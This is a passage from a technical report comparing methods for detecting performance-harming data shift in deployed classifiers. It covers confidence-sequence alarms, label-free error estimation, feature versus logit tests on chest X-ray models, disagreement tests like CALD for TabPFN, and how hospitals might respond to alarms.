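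The alarm also depends on the reference. A classifier is usually more confident on its training cases than on new ones, so a reference taken from them would make ordinary data look like a collapse in confidence. MD3 avoids this by using cross-validation, but it estimates $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ from only five numbers. If those were independent and normally distributed, the estimate could easily be anywhere from a third of the true value to 1.7 times the true value, so a $\theta$ of 2 doesn't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate. Lindstrom and colleagues use the first batch after training as the reference, which makes every later comparison depend on the peculiarities of 100 documents.

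A reference that moves with the data can miss a slow decline. Suppose the average margin falls by 0.005 every month and the alarm goes off at a fall of more than 0.02. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one will never raise an alarm, while one with a fixed reference will raise it in the fifth month. However, a fixed reference can become outdated for harmless reasons, such as a lasting change in the share of patients with tumours.

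### Alarms that remain valid at any time

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to solve the problem of repeated checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every case, and there is a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, so one can check the data as often as one likes.

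Their alarm compares the classifier's average error on the new data so far with its error on the reference data. It goes off only when the lower limit for the new error exceeds the upper limit for the reference error by more than a chosen tolerance. Whatever kind of shift occurs, the probability that the alarm ever goes off without a harmful change stays below a level set in advance. But the alarm needs labels for the new cases, though these can arrive late.

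In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace those labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it gives higher values to most of the cases with large errors. The method uses labelled reference data to set a cut-off, flags cases with values above it as likely errors, and tracks the share of flagged cases.

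Suppose that, of all the reference cases, the second model correctly flags 8% as errors and falsely flags another 2%, for a total of 10%. On new data, it flags 15%. If false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 13% must be real errors. The method subtracts allowances for sampling error, using a confidence sequence for the new data, and raises an alarm if the result is still clearly above the original 8%.

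The guarantee against false alarms depends on the share of false flags not rising. Nobody can check this without labels, but it held approximately in the experiments. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets with thousands of artificial shifts. It detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

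They also trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual states and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with only 2% false alarms, and needed about 430 cases on average to do so. The simpler version detected 1%. (Any increase in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small.)

Amoukou and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated binary classifier might not need a second model, because one could flag its predictions near 0.5. This would combine MD3's band with a confidence sequence. But the guarantee would be hard to keep if an error simply means a wrong label. A calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is right at least half the time even on its most ambiguous cases, so at least half of the flags would be false. In their experiments, they chose cut-offs that kept the proportion of false flags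 below 20% on the reference data.

The share of false flags would also rise whenever predictions gathered near the threshold. Suppose 10% of reference cases are in the band, with 4% wrong and 6% right, the latter being false flags. If the classifier then became less confident without changing any decision, the share in the band might rise to 20%. Subtracting the original 6% would give an estimate that at least 14% of all cases were errors in the band, even though the classifier made no more mistakes than before. A confidence sequence controls the random error in the share of ambiguous cases, but it can't establish that they are wrong.

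Other sequential methods make different assumptions. The alarm in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) needs no labels but covers only prevalence shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews two later methods, both from 2025. Prinster and colleagues developed a test that adapts to mild covariate shift and classifies harmful changes as concept shift or extreme covariate shift. That classification requires more than unlabelled outputs, since concept shift can leave them unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues worked on detecting model failures without labels. The 2026 paper criticises these two methods, and that of Amoukou and colleagues, for not specifying how an organisation should respond to an alarm. MD3's response, labelling a batch of new cases before changing anything, would work with any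 of these methods.

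## Output signals compared with input-shift and disagreement tests

A hospital can base an alarm on a classifier's outputs, on the incoming images, or on the features the network computes from those images. These three kinds of alarm often disagree. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested what each kind responds to.

They used two public classifiers that detect signs of disease in chest X-rays. Both have the same design, but their developers trained them on different collections of images. They applied both classifiers to images from a third collection and analysed five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 features, which a final linear layer turns into logits.

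### A change that leaves every output alone

If $h$ is the list of features, $W$ the weights of the final layer and $b$ its biases, the logits are $Wh+b$. Adding any $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$ to the features leaves the logits unchanged, because $W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$. For example, if a logit is $2h_1-h_2$, adding 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second does not change it.

The two classifiers have 18 outputs each, but seven are practically constant. With only eleven outputs that vary, the features can change along 1,013 of their 1,024 dimensions without affecting any output.

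Badea and colleagues took the direction $v$ in which the reference features vary most and removed the part that affects the logits:

$$v_{\text{null}}=v-W^\top(WW^\top)^+Wv$$

(The plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse.) They added this vector, scaled to three sizes, to every image's features in each classifier. No output changed by more than $4.1\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

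An MMD test on the features raised an alarm for all six changes, while the same test on the five logits raised none. The feature alarms were correct, since the features had changed, but no prediction had become better or worse. The changes also weren't unusually large, as their MMD values were within the range that ordinary alterations to the images produced.

The feature monitor can also miss shifts. It used only the 64 directions in which the reference features varied most, and it raised no alarm in six further tests where the features moved outside those directions.

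In an opposite control, the team changed the features so that all five logits rose by the same amount. With 200 images in each sample, the feature test detected five of six such changes and the logit test detected only three, so a test of the outputs can miss a change in them.

### Thirty altered versions of the same images

The main experiment altered 2,000 X-rays in ten ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring, rotating and adding noise, at three strengths each. Across both classifiers, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. On unaltered images, each test raised an alarm in one or two of 30 comparisons per classifier, so false alarms can't explain the difference.

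Under the typical alteration, about 87% of the squared movement of the features lay in directions with no effect on the five logits. The other 13% did affect them, and is about 26 times the share expected from movement in a random direction. Even so, most of what a feature monitor measures is irrelevant to the predictions. This is one way a hospital could show a huge input shift and no loss of performance, as site 5 did.

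Badea and colleagues then tested how well each signal predicted the harm from an alteration. They fitted a line relating the signal to the harm for nine kinds of alteration in one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. The baseline prediction was the average harm from the nine kinds.

The table shows the average error for the Brier score, then the errors for three metrics as multiples of the baseline's error. A multiple below 1 means a smaller error than the baseline's.

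| Signal | Error for Brier score | Brier score, relative | AUC, relative | F1, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0148 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift in mean probability | 0.0068 | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in mean logit | 0.0104 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD of the probabilities | 0.0126 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in mean features | 0.0153 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD of the features | 0.0164 | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

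The Brier score was 0.056 on the unaltered images, and the shift in mean probability best predicted how much it worsened on altered ones. For AUC and F1, the shift in mean probability was worse than having no predictor, and the MMD of the features predicted the harm best.

### Why the best signal depends on the metric

Suppose every predicted probability rises by $d$. The Brier score then changes by

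$$2d(\bar p-\bar y)+d^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the original average probability and $\bar y$ the share of positives. The two are equal for a calibrated classifier, so its Brier score gets worse by exactly $d^2$. A monitor that measures $d$ has measured the harm. The AUC doesn't change at all, because the cases keep their order. F1 depends on how many cases cross the threshold, which could be none or a great many for the same $d$.

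Conversely, in the earlier example where the two classes exchanged some of their scores, AUC fell while the average probability stayed the same.

Badea and colleagues point out that the mean probability has a built-in advantage for the Brier score, since both come from the same probabilities. It did still rank the alterations roughly in order of the AUC they cost, but the predicted sizes were wrong. The MMD of the probabilities, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, was almost as good for AUC as the MMD of the features. So the outputs did contain information about AUC, and averaging them lost it. (The team ran significance tests only for the Brier score, so the small differences in the AUC column may be chance.)

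Predictions can also collapse toward the threshold while the mean probability barely changes. In the invented tumour patches from the start of the report, the average margin fell from 0.30 to 0.06, but the mean probability only moved from 0.500 to 0.504, because the two groups approached the threshold from opposite sides. The shift in mean probability, which was the best signal for the Brier score, would have missed this failure. The experiment did not include the average margin as a separate signal.

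The study included a second model that predicts errors, based on the method of Amoukou and colleagues, but this model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. The team does not consider this a fair test of the method.

### How much weak classifiers matter

Before the experiment, Badea and colleagues required an average AUC of at least 0.75. The classifiers reached 0.733 and 0.714. Their plan did not cover both classifiers failing, so they kept them and limited their claims to what the monitors measure. A weak classifier has less performance to lose, which could change the ranking of the signals. Low AUC does not affect the result of the control with unchanged outputs, because that result follows from algebra.

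They later repeated the experiment with two other networks, whose final layers they had trained on the same collection that the test images came from. These networks reached 0.765 and 0.772. The feature test again detected all six changes that did not affect the outputs, and the logit test detected none of them. When the logits rose by a constant, the logit test detected the four larger increases and the feature test detected none.

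The shift in mean probability was again the best predictor of how much the Brier score worsened, with 0.40 times the baseline's error. This time the feature signals also beat the baseline, with 0.54 and 0.59 times its error, so their failure in the first experiment may have been specific to the classifiers used there. All 30 conditions were software alterations of the same X-rays, so a new scanner or patient population might produce a different ranking.

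### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Signals and performance can also diverge when the data has really changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. It compared earlier and later samples of 500 images, using an MMD test on a compressed version of each image together with the classifier's 14 outputs.

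The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

The stable AUC could mean the alarm was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the AUC couldn't show whether the classifier handled the new disease sensibly. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can become less accurate when the patient population changes. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When the team raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings changed more.

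The drift tests were also more sensitive to some shifts than to others. In samples of 4,000 images, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but never detected an increase in male patients with 500.

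### Making a model contradict itself

Disagreement tests measure how easily one can make a model contradict its own predictions on new data while it stays right on labelled reference cases. If this is easy, the reference labels do little to constrain the predictions on new data, so there is less reason to trust those predictions.

For example, a linear classifier might have two features, only the first of which varies in the reference data. If the new cases also differ only in the first feature, reversing their predictions means changing that feature's weight, which ruins the predictions on the reference cases. If the new cases have large values of the second feature, changing the second weight can reverse their predictions without making those on the reference cases worse.

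*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests of this kind. Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) trains a small group of models to disagree with the original classifier on the new batch, and uses the rate of disagreement to decide whether the shift is harmful. D3M (2025) uses a three-stage Bayesian test with stated error rates for false and missed alarms. Both need a classifier trained for one specific task.

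The newer method, CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), is for prior-fitted networks. These are models such as TabPFN and TabICL, whose developers train them once on millions of synthetic tables. A user supplies a table of labelled examples along with the new cases, and the network predicts the missing labels without further training. CALD works as follows:

1. Set aside 128 labelled reference cases, called the anchor, and record the network's predictions for a batch of 128 unlabelled cases.
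2. Train the network's last layers for 50 small steps, rewarding correct answers on the anchor and answers on the batch that differ from the recorded ones.
3. Record the loss on the anchor, then restore the original weights.
4. Do this for 50 batches of reference data and for the new batch. Raise an alarm if the new batch leaves an anchor loss below the lowest 5% of the reference values.

An alarm at a *low* loss may seem backwards, but a low loss means that the network could contradict itself on the batch without getting worse on the anchor. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the anchor loss, $g_e$ the gradient of the disagreement loss and $\eta$ the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

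$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2+g_a\cdot g_e\right)$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lVert g_a\rVert^2=4$, the anchor loss falls by 0.004 per step if the gradients are perpendicular. If they conflict, with $g_a\cdot g_e=-3$, it falls by only 0.001. Over 50 steps, if nothing else changed, the total decrease would be 0.20 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

This signal depends partly on confidence. In a binary classifier, the initial push against a prediction is proportional to the probability of the predicted class, so it is half as large at 0.5 as at 1.0. Low confidence can therefore lower the anchor loss by making $g_e$ smaller, while unfamiliar features can lower it by changing the direction of $g_e$.

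### CALD and average confidence on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on seven tabular datasets and seven image or text datasets that other networks had converted into features. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered TabPFN's accuracy by more than 4.8 points, a threshold based on sampling error. Seven shifts were harmful and seven were benign.

The table gives the share of batches on which each method was right, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on reference data. The author calculated the averages from the per-dataset results.

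| Method | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD of the features | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Average maximum probability | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CALD with TabICL | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The average maximum probability, which is the average confidence of the batch, detected harmful shifts as well as the better version of CALD did, with a tiny fraction of the computation. CALD raised fewer false alarms on benign shifts, but the difference wasn't large. The feature test raised an alarm in almost every case.

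The benign column also depends on a debatable limit for how much accuracy loss counts as benign. Shifts that lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on bank marketing data and 4.5 points on photographs of faces fell within that limit, but a hospital might well want an alarm for a loss of that size.

CALD's results were sensitive to the step size. On Camelyon17 tissue patches, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 95% to 86% at an unfamiliar hospital. Average confidence gave an alarm for 97% of the batches and CALD for 19%, but with the step size fixed at 0.001, CALD gave an alarm for all of them. The main results use a step size chosen separately for each dataset using known shifted data, which a hospital would not have. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee against false alarms covers only a step size fixed in advance. With such a step size, 6% to 7% of unshifted batches caused an alarm, within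 the guaranteed limit of 7%.

They also tried adding a second condition, that average confidence on the new batch be well below the average probability of the correct label on the anchor. This test used TabPFN, the fixed step size and a second version of Camelyon17. The averages for the middle row are again the author's.

| Rule for an alarm | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
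| CALD alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fall in confidence alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Nguyen and colleagues emphasise how much the second condition improves CALD on benign shifts. But the fall in confidence alone did better than CALD alone in both columns. Compared with the combined rule, it was silent on benign shifts less often, by 7 points, but detected harmful shifts more often, by 20 points, which is preferable for most purposes. The fixed step size disadvantaged CALD on three of the harmful datasets, so a better step size might narrow the gap.

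It also matters whether confidence rises or falls. On census data, accuracy rose by more than nine points when the new cases were women instead of men. The average maximum probability triggered an alarm for every batch in the first comparison, while the rule based on a fall in confidence triggered none. No confidence rule would work on a model that stays confident when it fails, as the image classifiers did on unseen subtypes.

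### When every case gets the same answer

Nguyen and colleagues also concluded from their analysis that a prior-fitted network gives the same answer for every new case far from the labelled examples. The network uses attention, which gives the most weight to the labelled examples most similar to the new case. If none are similar, the weights become roughly equal, so the network computes the same average features for every such case.

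This resembles the reversion to a constant that Kang and colleagues found in ordinary networks, except that the constant here depends on the labelled examples the user supplies rather than on class shares in a fixed training set.

If a classifier gives the same probabilities for every new case, its accuracy equals the share of those cases that belong to the class it rates most likely. Suppose it always gives class A a probability of 0.6. Its accuracy is 95% if 95% of the new cases belong to class A and 5% if 5% do, but its average confidence is 0.6 either way. A fall in confidence therefore correctly estimates the fall in accuracy only if the constant probabilities happen to match the class shares in the new data, which one can't check without labels.

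The argument holds strictly for networks with a single attention layer and for data that hardly overlap with the labelled examples. TabPFN and TabICL have many layers, so the team measured how closely their behaviour matches it. On a dataset for predicting the type of forest at a given location, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 90% to 7% when the new locations were at much higher elevations. As the share of high locations in a batch grew, the spread of TabPFN's features shrank by half. On bird photographs with unusual backgrounds, a milder shift, it shrank by only about a fifth. Most real shifts therefore stay far from the limit of complete collapse.

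### What the theorem leaves out

Under CALD's central theorem, the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted data than for reference data if the features of the new cases are close enough to perpendicular to those of the anchor. Nguyen and colleagues estimated both sides of this condition for ten datasets. The measure of overlap was at least 0.50 on every dataset, but it needed to be below 0.01 even in the most favourable case, so the theorem covers none of them.

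The underlying mechanism still seems to be real. On nine of the ten datasets, the two gradients conflicted more on reference data than on shifted data, as the proof requires. CALD's signal was close to zero on the exception and on the dataset with the weakest effect.

A second limit of feature monitors in general is that they can respond to shifts that don't affect accuracy. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong. A shift that doubles the share of those cases lowers accuracy by ten points. A shift that only changes the mix among the other 90% leaves accuracy the same, though it may change the features a great deal. CALD responds to both kinds of shift.

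Label-free methods cannot detect concept shift. When the team swapped the class labels of the new cases without changing the inputs, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets CALD's ability to detect the change stayed within 0.03 of its level without shift.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how directly the evidence concerns the predictions.

| Evidence | Reasonable next step |
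|---|---|
| Images or features have changed, outputs have not | Inspect the data source |
| Outputs have changed, or a disagreement test raises an alarm | Label a random sample |
| Labels show poor calibration but a stable AUC | Recalibrate, or move the threshold |
| Labels show a clear fall in AUC | Withdraw the model, or have people check its cases |

For the case in the first row, Badea and colleagues recommend checking scanner settings, image processing, the mix of devices and how images reach the model. They advise against withdrawing a model on this evidence alone. A change in the outputs justifies a stronger response, but it doesn't establish that the model makes more mistakes, because confidence can also fall harmlessly, as it did in the earlier examples.

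The labelled sample should include confident predictions, because a smaller sample of only the cases near the threshold would miss confident errors. About 100 random cases are enough for a rough estimate of accuracy, but measuring a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 36 actual positives, or about 3,600 random patches if only 1% contain tumour. A laboratory can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring patches and giving each of those labels less weight, but it still needs to label some low-scoring patches to find missed tumours.

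Kore and colleagues also describe using a drift alarm to correct the sample of patients checked for errors. Suppose a triage tool is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, a mix that once matched its patients. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the patients change to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the measured rate stays at 9.2%.

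Recalibration helps only while the model still ranks cases well. At site 4, where PathGen-CLIP's AUC fell by more than 0.2, recalibration would have brought the probabilities closer to the observed tumour rates without helping the model distinguish tumour from normal tissue.

Switching to a model designed for changing data may not help either. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN that its developers had trained to handle gradual change, and on the harmful shifts it was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the standard version.

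If labelling takes weeks and a missed tumour would delay treatment, a hospital may be right to have pathologists check every case as soon as the outputs change sharply, without waiting for labels, even though some of these interruptions will prove unnecessary. Badea and colleagues allow for this if the hospital has set the rule in advance. Kore and colleagues call for institutional guidance on what to do after an alarm.
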